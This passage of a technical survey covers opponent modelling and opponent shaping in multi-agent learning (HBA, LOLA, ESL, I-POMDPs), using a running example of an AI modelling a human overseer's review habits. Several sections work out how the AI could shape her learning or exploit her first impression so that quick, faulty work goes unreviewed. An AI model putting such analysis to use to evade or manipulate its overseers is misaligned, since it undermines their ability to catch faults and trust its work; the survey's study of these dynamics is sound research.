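Whether an adaptive agent can be modelled as a single type also depends on how much history the modeller keeps. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti et al., 2026) follows much recent work in training an agent against a fixed set of opponents with unchanging policies, with a new opponent drawn for each episode. It contrasts this with modelling one opponent that evolves between episodes. Suppose an AI starts every project with an empty record while its overseer remembers the last ten. Her reviews may depend entirely on what the AI has done, but most of that is missing from the AI's history. To the AI, she seems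 to change for no visible reason, although with a longer record it could model her as a single type.

### Tests that cannot be undone

Even when the right type is on the list, the AI may lose a lot by identifying it. Consider the earlier example of a person who responds to each of the AI's defections, with probability λ, by defecting for ever. The AI can get evidence about whether λ is 0.1 or 0.5 only by defecting, and if its first defection triggers retaliation, the odds stay at 5 to 1 in favour of 0.5.

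If she forgives the AI, the odds move towards the patient type, but more slowly, by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the two types are equally likely at the start, three forgiven defections would bring the odds to nearly 6 to 1, but there is a 57% chance that she retaliates at least once in those three tests.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier show how much the AI could lose by testing her. Suppose it discounts later rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$. Always cooperating earns 3 per round, for a discounted total of 30. If she is patient (λ = 0.1), defecting in every round is worth slightly more, about 31. If λ is 0.5, the best the AI can do after a first defection is to return to cooperating, for a total of about 22.6. If the two types are equally likely, a test is therefore worth at most 26.8 on average, even if the AI is told her type immediately afterwards. That is less than 30, so the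 AI should cooperate without finding out her type. It would need to be about 88% sure that she is patient before a test could be worth more than cooperating.

HBA would also decline the test if it planned far enough ahead, and its odds would then stay even forever. Ordinary exploration in reinforcement learning relies on trying an action many times and averaging the results, which is impossible when the first try may end the cooperation permanently. The information is also least useful when the test goes badly, since λ no longer matters after a retaliation. To predict how an overseer would react to a serious breach, an AI has to use other evidence, such as how she treated other systems or what she says when asked, and include it in the prior.

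The problem is milder with an overseer who learns, but it remains. She may forgive a fault, but it stays in her count, so the AI has only one chance to see how she reacts to the first fault in a clean record. Her model of the AI has changed by the time it acts again.

### Why early moves still matter after the AI knows the type

Because of the same problem, the AI's starting probabilities matter more than one might expect. Designers usually choose a uniform prior, because a few observations can overwhelm it. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) tested whether a uniform prior is safe.

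They used a standard set of 78 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. In 21 of the games both players have the same favourite outcome, and in the other 57 they don't. HBA had a list of ten types, nine that software had generated and one that was the other player's true type. It played each game ten times against each of three kinds of opponent:

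- a randomly generated type, for 100 rounds;
- a *fictitious player*, for 10,000 rounds, which counts how often HBA has taken each action, treats those frequencies as fixed probabilities and plays its best response to them;
- a *conditioned* fictitious player, also for 10,000 rounds, which keeps a separate count for each outcome of the previous round.

Both kinds of fictitious player are learning agents in the sense above, and HBA's list included each as a single type. For these two opponents, the study excluded games in which one of the opponent's actions was better whatever HBA did, leaving 48 games.

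The study compared ten ways of setting the prior. One was uniform, and another, used as a control, gave almost no probability to a random half of the types. Four "value" priors favoured types according to the payoffs over five rounds if HBA played optimally against them. The Utility prior used HBA's own payoff, the Stackelberg prior used the other player's, and the Welfare and Fairness priors used the sum and the product of the two. These four priors raised the values to the tenth power, which magnified small differences. If HBA could earn 20 points against one type and 15 against another, the Utility prior favoured the first by about 18 to 1. The last four priors used the same measures but set the probabilities to limit the loss from planning against the wrong type.

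HBA often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. Yet the prior affected its long-run payoffs against every kind of opponent and in both classes of game. Albrecht and colleagues attribute this to HBA's opening moves, which differ with the prior. The other player adapts to those moves, and HBA then has to respond to behaviour it helped to shape.

An invented game of the same kind shows how this can last. Each player chooses A or B. Both get 4 points if both choose A and 3 if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 1 and the one who chose B gets 2. A fictitious player chooses A only if HBA has chosen it in more than half of the rounds so far. Suppose HBA's prior favours a type that always chooses B, so HBA chooses B for the first five rounds and then identifies the other player as a fictitious player. To move the player to A, HBA has to choose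 A six times while the player still chooses B, getting 1 point instead of 3 each time. After that it gets 4 per round instead of 3. Switching to A raises its total payoff only if it plans at least 19 rounds ahead. With a shorter horizon, it keeps choosing B and gets 3 instead of 4 for the rest of the 10,000 rounds, even though it has identified the player's type correctly.

Deeper planning made the prior matter less in some of the study's games and more in others. If two types differ only in the distant future, a short-sighted planner makes the same first move whatever its prior. A planner that looks somewhat further ahead sees the difference, so its first move depends on its prior. The prior stops having this effect only when the planner looks far enough ahead to correct a bad first move.

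The Utility prior consistently raised HBA's own payoffs, and the Stackelberg prior consistently raised the other player's payoffs as well as welfare and fairness. The random control did not differ consistently from the uniform prior, so concentrating the probability on fewer types doesn't explain the result. The prior can't have changed who the other player was, so any gain must have come from HBA's opening moves. A prior over adaptive agents is therefore partly a choice of opening strategy. An AI that starts by assuming its overseer is the type it would profit from most will treat her as that type while she is forming her first impression of it.

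The study is good evidence that early moves have lasting effects on simple learners, but the fictitious player's model of HBA was crude. It assumed that HBA chose with fixed probabilities, and the conditioned version conditioned those probabilities only on the previous round. Neither version modelled HBA as learning about it or planning around its reactions. Both also change slowly, since after 1,000 rounds one more observation moves a simple frequency by less than 0.001. A person who asked why the AI had opened as it did could revise her view much faster, or could hold the opening against it for longer.

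### Planning through another agent's learning

HBA influences a learner through ordinary planning over its list of types. In *opponent shaping*, this influence is the main purpose, and the agent chooses its behaviour for its effect on what the other agent will learn. The field began with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method by Foerster and colleagues.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be their expected payoffs. A *naive learner* treats the other agent as fixed and moves its own numbers in whichever direction raises its payoff, so agent 2 changes by $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, where $\eta$ is its learning rate. LOLA assumes that agent 2 learns in this way and maximises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, its own payoff after agent 2's next learning step. With a step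 size $\delta$, this leads to the update

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\Big[\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\Big].$$

A naive learner would use only the first term in the brackets. The second term multiplies how much agent 2's policy matters to agent 1 by how much agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns.

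In the running case, let $q$ be the share of submissions on which the AI works quickly and $r$ the overseer's review rate. If quick work always contains a fault and careful work never does, then $V_1 = 2 + q(1 - 3r)$ and $V_2 = -r - 5q(1-r)$. Suppose $q$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.2. The naive term is $1 - 3r = 0.4$, so a naive AI would work quickly more often. The second term is $\eta \times (-3q) \times 5$, which is −0.75 if the overseer's learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. The sum is −0.35, so a LOLA agent would work quickly less often, because the overseer would learn from the extra faults to review more.

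The answer depends on $\eta$. If the overseer's learning rate is really 0.02, the second term is only −0.15 and the sum is +0.25, so the AI should have moved the other way. *COLA* (2022) criticises LOLA for assuming a learning rate that may not match the opponent's real one. LOLA's assumptions are also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* calls such agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape the other agent without adapting to its shaping.

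Even so, LOLA worked well in small games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners usually ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents learned to play roughly tit-for-tat (copying the other's last move). The basic method needs access to the opponent's parameters, but when Foerster and colleagues estimated these from the opponent's actions instead, LOLA agents still learned to cooperate in a simple grid-world task.

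*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) compares later methods by whether they require the opponent's actions, its policy, its payoffs or an assumed learning rule. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses Advantage Alignment, which replaces LOLA's look-ahead with a simpler calculation. The method favours actions that are good for the other player after rounds that went better than expected for the agent, and actions that hurt the other player after rounds that went worse than expected. It still needs an estimate of what is good for the other player.

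An agent can also learn by trial how to influence another agent's learning, without modelling the learning rule. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with two copies of a small language model, which played five 20-round games in sequence. The naive learner updated after each game, while the shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after all five, so training rewarded it for its effect on the other's learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners each earned 1.00 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. A shaper earned 3.96 against a naive learner, which earned 0.10. Shaping helped both players in a Stag Hunt, where coordination gives each the highest payoff, and raised their average payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96.

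The shaper needed a lot of practice with its opponent, though not a formula for how that opponent learned. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each opponent they tested, whereas an AI meeting a person for the first time has had no practice with that person. They also tried only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation, and every opponent used the same kind of learning algorithm.

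*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that an agent cannot reliably earn its Stackelberg value against a learner whose payoffs it doesn't know if it knows only that the learner is *no-regret*. A no-regret learner's average payoff in the long run is at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. The Stackelberg value is the most an agent can earn per round by committing to one mixture of actions and letting the other respond optimally. If the overseer loses 5 from a missed fault, the AI's best commitment is to work quickly just under 20% of the time, which she accepts, and its payoff is close to 2.2. If she loses 10, the best share is just under 10% and the payoff is close to 2.1. An AI that assumes 5 when the truth is 10 works quickly too often, so she reviews everything and the AI gets about 1.6, less than the 2 it would earn from careful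 work alone.

Earlier work had shown that an agent who knows the learner's payoffs can, under mild conditions, get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value. Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which the learner's payoffs are one of only two possibilities. For any method the agent uses, some no-regret learner prevents it from reaching the Stackelberg value in one of the two cases, and the agent's total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The learner can hide its preferences while the agent is exploring, because a no-regret learner only has to do well in the long run. So a list of two candidate payoffs that includes the true one is not enough if the learning rule could be any no-regret algorithm. A type here has to specify how the learner learns as well as what it wants.

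Knowing more about the learner's rule removes the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues show that the agent can recover the payoffs and reach the Stackelberg value if the learner either has two actions and always adjusts towards a higher payoff, or uses a particular gradient method with known step sizes. In both cases the agent explores first and then commits, leaving a safety margin for errors in its estimate. The time needed can still be prohibitive. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the best commitment grows polynomially with the number of actions against one class of learners, but exponentially against another.

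Agents that react without learning are easier to plan around. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a population whose members decide how much to donate to each other based on reputation. One agent fits a model of each member's policy to public observations, then calculates how its own actions will affect its reputation and, through that, what others donate to it. It received 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, the same as a version with direct access to the others' policies. But the others followed fixed rules, so the agent's models didn't go out of date while it was using them.

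An agent that is good at modelling others may become easier to shape. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained an agent against many simple strategies in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, until it could recognise an unfamiliar opponent and adopt a best response within a single game. They then froze the agent, so that it still adapted during play but by a fixed rule, which made it exactly one type. A second agent trained against it and learned to extort it, by making cooperation on unfair terms the frozen agent's best response. When two such extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

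Weis and colleagues found the same outcome when they trained learning agents that played half their games against each other and half against simple strategies. The agents ended up defecting if they knew from the start whom they were facing, and cooperated only when each had to work out from the history what kind of player the other was.

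## Learning the types from data in multiagent reinforcement learning

In the examples so far, a person wrote the AI's list of types or a program generated it from the rules of a game. An overseer is hard to describe this way because few people could write down what makes her suspicious of a submission and how long the suspicion lasts. Researchers in multiagent reinforcement learning therefore try to learn types from behaviour, mainly in four ways.

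| Approach | Input | What training aims at | Use with a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of saved policies | Games played by each policy | A way to recognise each policy | Estimate which policy the agent follows and respond to it |
| Types with adjustable parameters | The agent's observed actions | Parameter values that make those actions likely | Update the types' probabilities and their parameters |
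| Learned vector | The learner's own observations | Numbers that help predict the other agent | Give the numbers to the learner's policy |
| Language model | A record of past interaction | Usually nothing, since the model already exists | Explain or imitate the agent, then choose a reply |

Whichever approach a designer chooses, the learner can only pick up patterns that the agents in its training data showed. In most of this work, none of those agents modelled the learner, so it could not learn how agents behave when they do.

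### A library of saved policies

To build a library, a designer trains a set of partner policies, saves them and records games between the learner and each one. The designer knows which policy produced each game, so a classifier can learn to recognise the policy from the history. The learner can also apply Bayes' rule directly, since each saved policy gives a probability for every action. During play, the learner estimates which policy it faces and uses a response prepared for that policy. DRON, a neural network from 2016, was an early version of this approach. It had separate components for different opponent strategies, but Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues point out that it needed hand-made descriptions of the opponent.

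Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained sets of opponents for a predator-prey game and a food-gathering game, and in some sets they rewarded the opponents for behaving differently from one another. They then tested several kinds of learner against the opponents from training and new ones. The learners generally did worse against the new opponents.

A company could build a library of overseer types from its review records. But those reviews reflected what people believed about the earlier systems they were supervising. The records might show how often each person reviewed, but not how she would respond to an AI that planned around her.

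### Types with adjustable parameters

Albrecht and Stone's method estimates the unknown numbers inside a type, but the designer still has to write the formula that contains them. In *Epistemic Social Learning*, Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) have the learner work out the contents of the types as well, so the designer chooses only the number of types.

Their method, ESL, uses $K$ *prototypes*. Each prototype gives every action a probability that doesn't depend on the history, so it describes what the previous section called a fixed agent. The learner uses the same prototypes for every agent it meets, but keeps a separate belief about which prototype each one matches. To predict an agent's action, it averages the prototypes, weighted by this belief. It then chooses its own action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \times \text{expected payoff})$, so a higher $\lambda$ makes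 it more likely to choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

Learning happens at two speeds. After every observed action, the learner updates its belief with Bayes' rule. After every $M$ observations, it also adjusts the prototypes. If $\theta_k$ holds the numbers that determine prototype $k$, $\pi_k(a)$ is the probability that the prototype gives to the observed action, and $b_k$ is the learner's belief in the prototype just before the observation, the adjustment is

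$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \gamma \cdot \text{average of } b_k \,\nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi_k(a),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size. The adjustment makes the observed actions more probable under the prototypes that the agent seemed to match. Nobody has to label the agents.

ESL also keeps every belief above a floor, which was 0.0001 in the experiments. This lets it adapt faster when an agent changes. Suppose one prototype gives 80% to action A and 10% each to B and C, while another gives 80% to B and 10% each to A and C. Each time the agent takes B, the odds in favour of the second prototype rise by a factor of 8. After 100 rounds with an agent that matches the first, ordinary Bayesian updating would leave odds of about $8^{70}$ to 1 against the second. If the agent then switched to the second, the learner would need roughly another 100 rounds to favour it. With the floor, the odds can't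 exceed about 10,000 to 1, so the learner would favour the second prototype after five B's in a row.

Shukla and colleagues tested ESL on twelve artificial games with three actions per player: four cooperative games, four in which the players gain by coordinating, and four adversarial games. In each run, a single learner played 1,000 rounds, each against one of three opponents picked at random. The opponents changed behaviour every 200 rounds and occasionally in between. After a change, an opponent first chose actions at random, then shifted over 80 rounds towards taking a favourite action 80% of the time. In two of the three possible behaviours the favourite was fixed, and in the third it was the action the learner had just taken.

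The main measure was *regret after a switch*. This is the expected reward of the best response to the opponent's true probabilities minus the reward the learner received, summed over encounters within 100 rounds of a switch. The table gives averages over ten runs of each game.

| Method | How it treats the prototypes | Regret after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| ESL | Keeps adjusting them | 163.0 |
| Online EM | Learns them from the last 50 observations | 187.1 |
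| Fixed-K | Never changes them | 203.6 |
| SA-FP | Never changes them, but expects agents to switch between them | 207.8 |

Fixed-K and SA-FP represent the library approach, but they kept prototypes that had not been fitted to the opponents. When ESL started from the same random prototypes as SA-FP, it still had 49 points less regret, so a better starting point doesn't explain its advantage. But this shows only that improving a poor library helps, and ESL might not beat a library made from good data.

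Much of the regret also came from random choices by the learner. In separate runs, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut ESL's regret from 158 to 81, a bigger change than any difference between methods in the table. Using two prototypes for three behaviours raised regret by about 13 points, while using five gave no clear gain. Giving each opponent its own prototypes made no clear difference, so there is little evidence that pooling experience across opponents helped. ESL's advantage was largest on switches big enough to change the learner's best response in most cases. Online EM did slightly better on medium-sized switches.

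None of the opponents modelled the learner. One behaviour copied the learner's last action, but by a fixed rule, and opponents switched between behaviours on a schedule or at random, regardless of what the learner did. Shukla and colleagues make no claim about opponents that adapt to ESL's learning. They prove a result about the prototypes' long-run behaviour, but it assumes that the adjustments shrink over time. The main experiments used adjustments of constant size, so the proof doesn't cover them.

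The prototypes have the same weakness as the pair of fixed review rates in the earlier example. If an overseer reviews more often after finding an error, ESL can adjust after several reviews, but it can't predict the change.

### Why a better forecast can lead to worse adaptation

SA-FP had the highest regret of the four methods but made the most accurate forecasts after a switch. Shukla and colleagues also prove that one model can predict the data that a learner's own choices produce better than another does, yet leave the learner worse off when the other agent changes.

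Their construction can be restated with an AI and a human overseer. Each round, the AI sends her either a summary or a full report. The version she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. The AI learns which she wanted only from her comments, and she comments only on full reports. At first she wants summaries. The AI sends summaries in 90% of rounds and full reports in the rest as a test, and she always comments that the full reports are too long.

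Now compare two models of her, each with one type that wants summaries and one that wants full reports. In the separated model, these types give the comment "too long" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. In the merged model, both types give it 0.95, so nothing she says can tell them apart. Suppose the floor on beliefs is 0.01. The separated model must keep at least 1% on the wrong type, so it predicts each comment with a probability of at most

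$$0.99 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.941.$$

The merged model predicts it with probability 0.95. On the data the AI has collected, the merged model is the better predictor.

Then the overseer starts to want full reports. Under the merged model, her new comments are equally likely for both types, so the AI's belief never changes. It keeps sending summaries in 90% of rounds, and over the next 100 rounds it loses about 180 points compared with always sending full reports. Under the separated model, each new comment multiplies the odds by 19, so two comments overturn odds of 99 to 1. On average, the AI sends at most 18 unwanted summaries before it receives both comments, and so loses at most 36 points.

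In the main version of the proof, the AI tests less often as it becomes more confident, so the two models also get different amounts of evidence. Shukla and colleagues show that the mismatch remains when both models see the same tests before the change, as in this example. So the problem can arise even if the learner doesn't influence its own data, though that influence affects how much evidence each model gets. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are or whether ESL would learn the separated model.

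An AI that only ever submits careful work has a similar problem with types F and H from the earlier example, which differ only after the overseer finds an error. A designer who compares models by how well they predict this AI's record has no reason to keep the one that includes the overseer's reaction to errors.

### Learned vectors and maps

Instead of choosing from a list of types, a network can compress an agent's behaviour into a vector, a list of numbers that the learner's policy takes as an extra input. LIAM and MeLIBA, both from 2021, trained vectors from which a second network could predict the other agent's actions. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues combine four vectors in a method called MIX. Separate networks compute the vectors from the learner's own observations and previous actions. Each has a different training target:

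- the other agent's next action;
- what the other agent currently observes;
- a future state of the environment;
- the learner's own future rewards.

Another component learns how much weight to give each vector. Training requires records of what the other agent saw and did, but the learner doesn't need these records during play.

No target was best in every environment. In a small poker game, where an opponent's observations include a hidden card, the vectors for the opponent's observations and for future states mattered most. In two of the other three environments, the vector for the learner's own future rewards mattered most. A simple classifier also identified the learner's opponent from the vectors with accuracy well above chance, so the vectors contain something like a type, although nobody defined one.

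The opponents were hand-written poker players, a football game's built-in players and already trained policies. Because their policies stayed fixed, the results don't show whether a vector could stay accurate for an opponent that was revising its model of the learner. The method would also need records of what an overseer saw during training, which may be hard to get when the overseer is a person.

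The learned summary can also be a map of the opponent's likely destinations. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied two agents that compete for food on an 11 by 11 grid and see only nearby squares. A network takes up to 50 of the learner's past observations and estimates the probability that each square is the opponent's destination. After each game, the program creates training labels by marking steps with the square where the opponent next reached food. During play, the learner's decision network receives the predicted map alongside its other inputs.

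The sparser of two grids had seven pieces of food, so an equal split would give each agent 3.5. The learner trained against a "greedy" opponent, which goes for the nearest food but turns away if it believes the learner is closer. With the shorter range of vision and the more reliable of two training methods, the learner collected 3.33 pieces on average, compared with 2.69 for a learner without the map. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the map after training, the average fell to 2.23. The drop suggests that the learner relied on the predictions, although it may also have done worse because its training never included a blank map.

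In the same conditions, the map gained the learner 0.31 pieces against an opponent that picks its target food at random, which the learner hadn't met in training. Against a "tracker" that sees the whole grid and races to the food nearest the learner, the gain was only 0.12, well within the variation between runs. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the tracker's target depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. With the less reliable training method, the learner with the map gained 0.52 against the tracker, but blanking the map didn't reduce the gain. That benefit came from steadier training rather than from predictions during play. Each setting had only three training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

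The tracker is the closest of these opponents to an overseer, since its actions depend on the learner. But it responds to the learner's position, which the learner already knows. Predicting an overseer could be much more useful, because she responds to her beliefs about the AI, which the AI doesn't know. No opponent in training or testing responded to beliefs about the learner.

### Language models that explain or imitate an agent

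A language model can suggest hypotheses about an agent without any training on that agent. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to build a graph of how an opponent decides. After each of the opponent's actions, the language model suggests a belief or intermediate step that might have led from the observable facts to the action. The program adds this suggestion to the graph or, if an equivalent is already there, adds one to its count. It keeps only the suggestions with the highest counts. To predict the next action, the language model works through the graph from the observations to the action, using examples from earlier rounds.

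These counts measure how often the language model offered an explanation, not how well the explanation predicted the opponent. A plausible but wrong explanation of an overseer could therefore stay in the graph. The opponents Cao and colleagues consider include fixed, rule-based and adaptive strategies, but an adaptive strategy doesn't necessarily model the learner.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, have a language model imitate the opponent instead. In one of their games, a seller with a production cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 bargain in ordinary language for up to ten turns. They then bargain again, with the record of earlier negotiations to draw on. Before each message, the learner generates five strategies and drafts a message for each. A second language model summarises the opponent's habits from the record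 and plays the opponent in a simulation of the rest of the negotiation. The learner sends the draft with the best simulated result. When the imitator is uncertain how the opponent would respond, it is instructed to lean towards an outcome that favours the learner, which encourages the learner to try new approaches.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with others using three language models, in two positions in each of two games. On average it did better than ordinary prompting in all twelve comparisons, and it came first in eleven. Simulating the opponent wasn't always the reason for the gain. With Qwen3 as the seller, the method gained 18.5 points over ordinary prompting, while one that scored drafts without simulating the opponent gained 18.1. With Qwen3 as the buyer, the gains were 10.0 and 4.1.

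The imitator copies the opponent's average behaviour so far, much as a fictitious player does, and so treats the opponent as stationary. Liu and colleagues defend this with a result for simpler games, where a learner that adds suitable random noise to its choices is a no-regret learner even if the opponent changes. However, the result takes the opponent's moves as given, so it doesn't account for how they would have differed if the learner had behaved differently. This is the main concern with an overseer who responds to the AI.

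The method uses no training population, but its test opponents did adapt. They remembered earlier negotiations, and one kind tried to infer the learner's private information. Liu and colleagues also let both sides use the simulation method, so each was imitating the other. In their second game, where the players trade resources, the combined payoff was highest when both sides used the method, but that doesn't show that either side's imitation stayed accurate while both were adapting.

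### Testing against opponents that model the learner

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) trained language models on games against opponents, some of which model the learner (the language model being trained). In each of 50 rounds, a seeker and a hider choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. Some opponents follow simple rules, such as repeating a choice that won. Others reason about the learner to a set depth. ToM0 (short for theory of mind, level 0) estimates how often the learner chooses each place. ToM1 treats the learner as a ToM0, so it models how the learner is modelling it. ToM2 allows that the learner may be a ToM0 or a ToM1. Because these opponents are programs, the researchers know the probability that each will choose a given place and what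 it expects the learner to do.

Before training, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B won 36.5% of its rounds against ToM2 as a seeker and 35.6% as a hider. After training on recorded games labelled with suitable actions, it won 52.3% and 48.8%. But a player who chooses by tossing a coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent in this game, so Qwen could have improved by becoming less predictable, without modelling ToM2 at all. Against GPT-5.4, which wasn't among the training opponents, the trained model won 51.9% of its rounds as a seeker but only 35.3% as a hider.

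To test prediction separately from play, Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to state the probability that the opponent would choose a given place. When the prompt gave the opponent's type and parameters, the root-mean-square error on new games was 11 percentage points. Without this information, it was 23 points. Further training with the information left out of half the examples reduced the error on prompts without it to 18 points, compared with 22 after the same amount of training with the information always present. Predictions improved for ToM1 and ToM2 opponents but got worse for ToM0.

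GPT-5.4 had a similar difficulty. When it had to infer from the history what the opponent expected the learner to do, its answers were less accurate than always answering 50%. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true expectation, and it chose the best action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using a correct account of the opponent's belief than at inferring one. This test covered only 54 decisions in six games. The games were recorded, so the model's predictions could not affect what the opponent did next.

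A model can also forecast the next action correctly and still have gaps. The ToM0 program tracks two numbers, the ToM1 program 13, and the ToM2 program 37. Xie and colleagues constructed cases in which an opponent's current probability was the same but its next update differed.

Each ToM opponent has a fixed depth of reasoning and fixed learning parameters, so it is a single type no matter how much its beliefs change. These experiments do not test an opponent that changes how it reasons about the learner, as an overseer might if she began to suspect that the AI was choosing its work for its effect on her.

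## Nested models in interactive POMDPs

If a type is only a rule from histories to actions, an overseer's opinion of the AI is implicit in the rule. The interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, makes that opinion explicit. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi added models of the other agent to the hidden state of an ordinary POMDP, so the planning agent keeps probabilities for both the state of the world and what the other agent believes.

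### Interactive states

In an I-POMDP, the agent's belief covers *interactive states*. Each one pairs a physical state with a model of the other agent. If $i$ is the modeller and $j$ the agent it models, the set of interactive states is

$$IS_i = S \times M_j,$$

where $S$ contains the physical states and $M_j$ the possible models of $j$. "This change has a fault, and the overseer thinks 10% of the AI's changes are faulty" is one interactive state. Replacing 10% with 30% gives another with the same physical state.

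A model of $j$ consists of what $j$ has observed so far, a function that turns those observations into action probabilities, and a description of how the environment produces the observations. In a *subintentional* model, the function isn't derived from beliefs or goals. An *intentional* model is a belief-based type, so $j$'s actions follow from its belief and its frame. The frame covers everything else about $j$, such as its abilities and preferences.

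The rest of the definition lists the two agents' actions, how these change the physical state, what $i$ can observe, and $i$'s rewards. Unlike HBA, an I-POMDP can include actions that the modeller doesn't see. For example, an overseer might read the AI's logs without leaving a trace, and the AI would have to infer this from later events. The rewards may also depend on $j$'s model, so a designer could give an AI a preference for being trusted. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect, however, that usually only the physical state will matter.

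### Updating a belief about a belief

After the AI has acted and observed something, it updates its belief in five steps:

1. It solves each model of the overseer, which gives the probability of each action she might have taken.
2. It works out how the two agents' actions may have changed the physical state.
3. It works out what she may have observed in the new state.
4. For each of those possible observations, it updates her belief as she would.
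5. It weights each resulting pair of state and model by how well the pair predicts what the AI itself observed, then rescales.

The first four steps make up the *prediction* and the last is the *correction*. In symbols, if $b$ is the AI's belief and $\theta_j$ is an intentional model of the overseer, the prediction for each of her possible actions $a_j$ is

$$\hat b(s', \theta_j' \mid a_j) = \sum_{s,\,\theta_j} b(s,\theta_j)\,\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\,T(s,a,s') \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a,o_j)\,\big[\theta_j' = \mathrm{SE}(\theta_j,a_j,o_j)\big],$$

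and the correction is

$$b'(s',\theta_j') = \beta \sum_{a_j} O_i(s',a,o_i)\,\hat b(s',\theta_j' \mid a_j).$$

Here $a$ is the pair of actions, $T$ gives the probability of reaching the new state $s'$, and $O_i$ and $O_j$ give the probabilities of the agents' observations $o_i$ and $o_j$. $\mathrm{SE}(\theta_j,a_j,o_j)$ is the model of the overseer after she updates her belief. The square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

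If the overseer also models the AI, computing $\mathrm{SE}$ means applying the same two formulas from her side, and possibly again from the AI's side as she imagines it. For a subintentional model, the program only adds the new observation to the model's record. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that the resulting belief captures everything in the AI's past observations that matters for its next choice, as in an ordinary POMDP.

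### Two assumptions about autonomy

The update depends on two assumptions, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use to express that the agents are autonomous. The *model non-manipulability assumption* is that "Agents' actions do not change the other agents' models directly." The *model non-observability assumption* is that "Agents cannot observe other's models directly."

The non-manipulability assumption allows any influence that passes through what the other agent observes. An AI can choose its work for its effect on the overseer's opinion, since she sees the work and draws her own conclusions. The assumption excludes actions that directly change the other agent's beliefs, preferences or memory, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare to mind control. An agent may still affect how well the other can see. If an agent can switch off the lights, the designer includes the lighting in the physical state.

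Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's proof of the update formula is stricter than their wording of non-manipulability. The proof uses that assumption to hold the other agent's frame constant from one step to the next, so the frame can't change even when neither agent's action is the cause. An agent that learns that faults are common fits the model, because only its belief changes. An agent that comes to care twice as much about faults doesn't fit, unless the designer ties its preferences to something in the physical state.

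Under non-observability, the modeller can infer the other agent's beliefs and preferences from its behaviour but cannot observe them directly. If the other agent announces its beliefs, the modeller has to treat the announcement as evidence that may be mistaken or dishonest. Both assumptions suit two separate robots better than an AI whose overseer can retrain it and read its internal records.

### Building the levels

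If the nesting had no limit, Harsanyi's regress would return, and a program could approach the correct update but never finish computing it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the beliefs up from the lowest level and stop at a chosen *strategy level*.

A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state. It treats the other agent's actions as noise with fixed probabilities, which it never revises. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent's models of the other agent go up to level 1, and so on. An agent's list can include models from every level below its own, as well as subintentional models.

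Take a single submission in the running case, where quick work always has a fault and careful work never does. With the earlier payoffs, the AI works quickly if it thinks the chance of a review is below one third, and the overseer reviews if she thinks the chance of a fault is above 20%. Suppose each level-0 agent thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action, and each higher-level agent thinks the other is exactly one level below it.

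| Level | What the AI expects | What the AI does | What the overseer expects | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even odds of a review | Careful work | Even odds of a fault | Reviews |
| 1 | A review | Careful work | Careful work | Accepts |
| 2 | Acceptance | Quick work | Careful work | Accepts |
| 3 | Acceptance | Quick work | Quick work | Reviews |
| 4 | A review | Careful work | Quick work | Reviews |

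At level 4 both agents behave as they did at level 0, so the pattern repeats every four levels. Adding more levels doesn't make their behaviour converge in this game, and the AI's choice depends on the level at which the designer stops.

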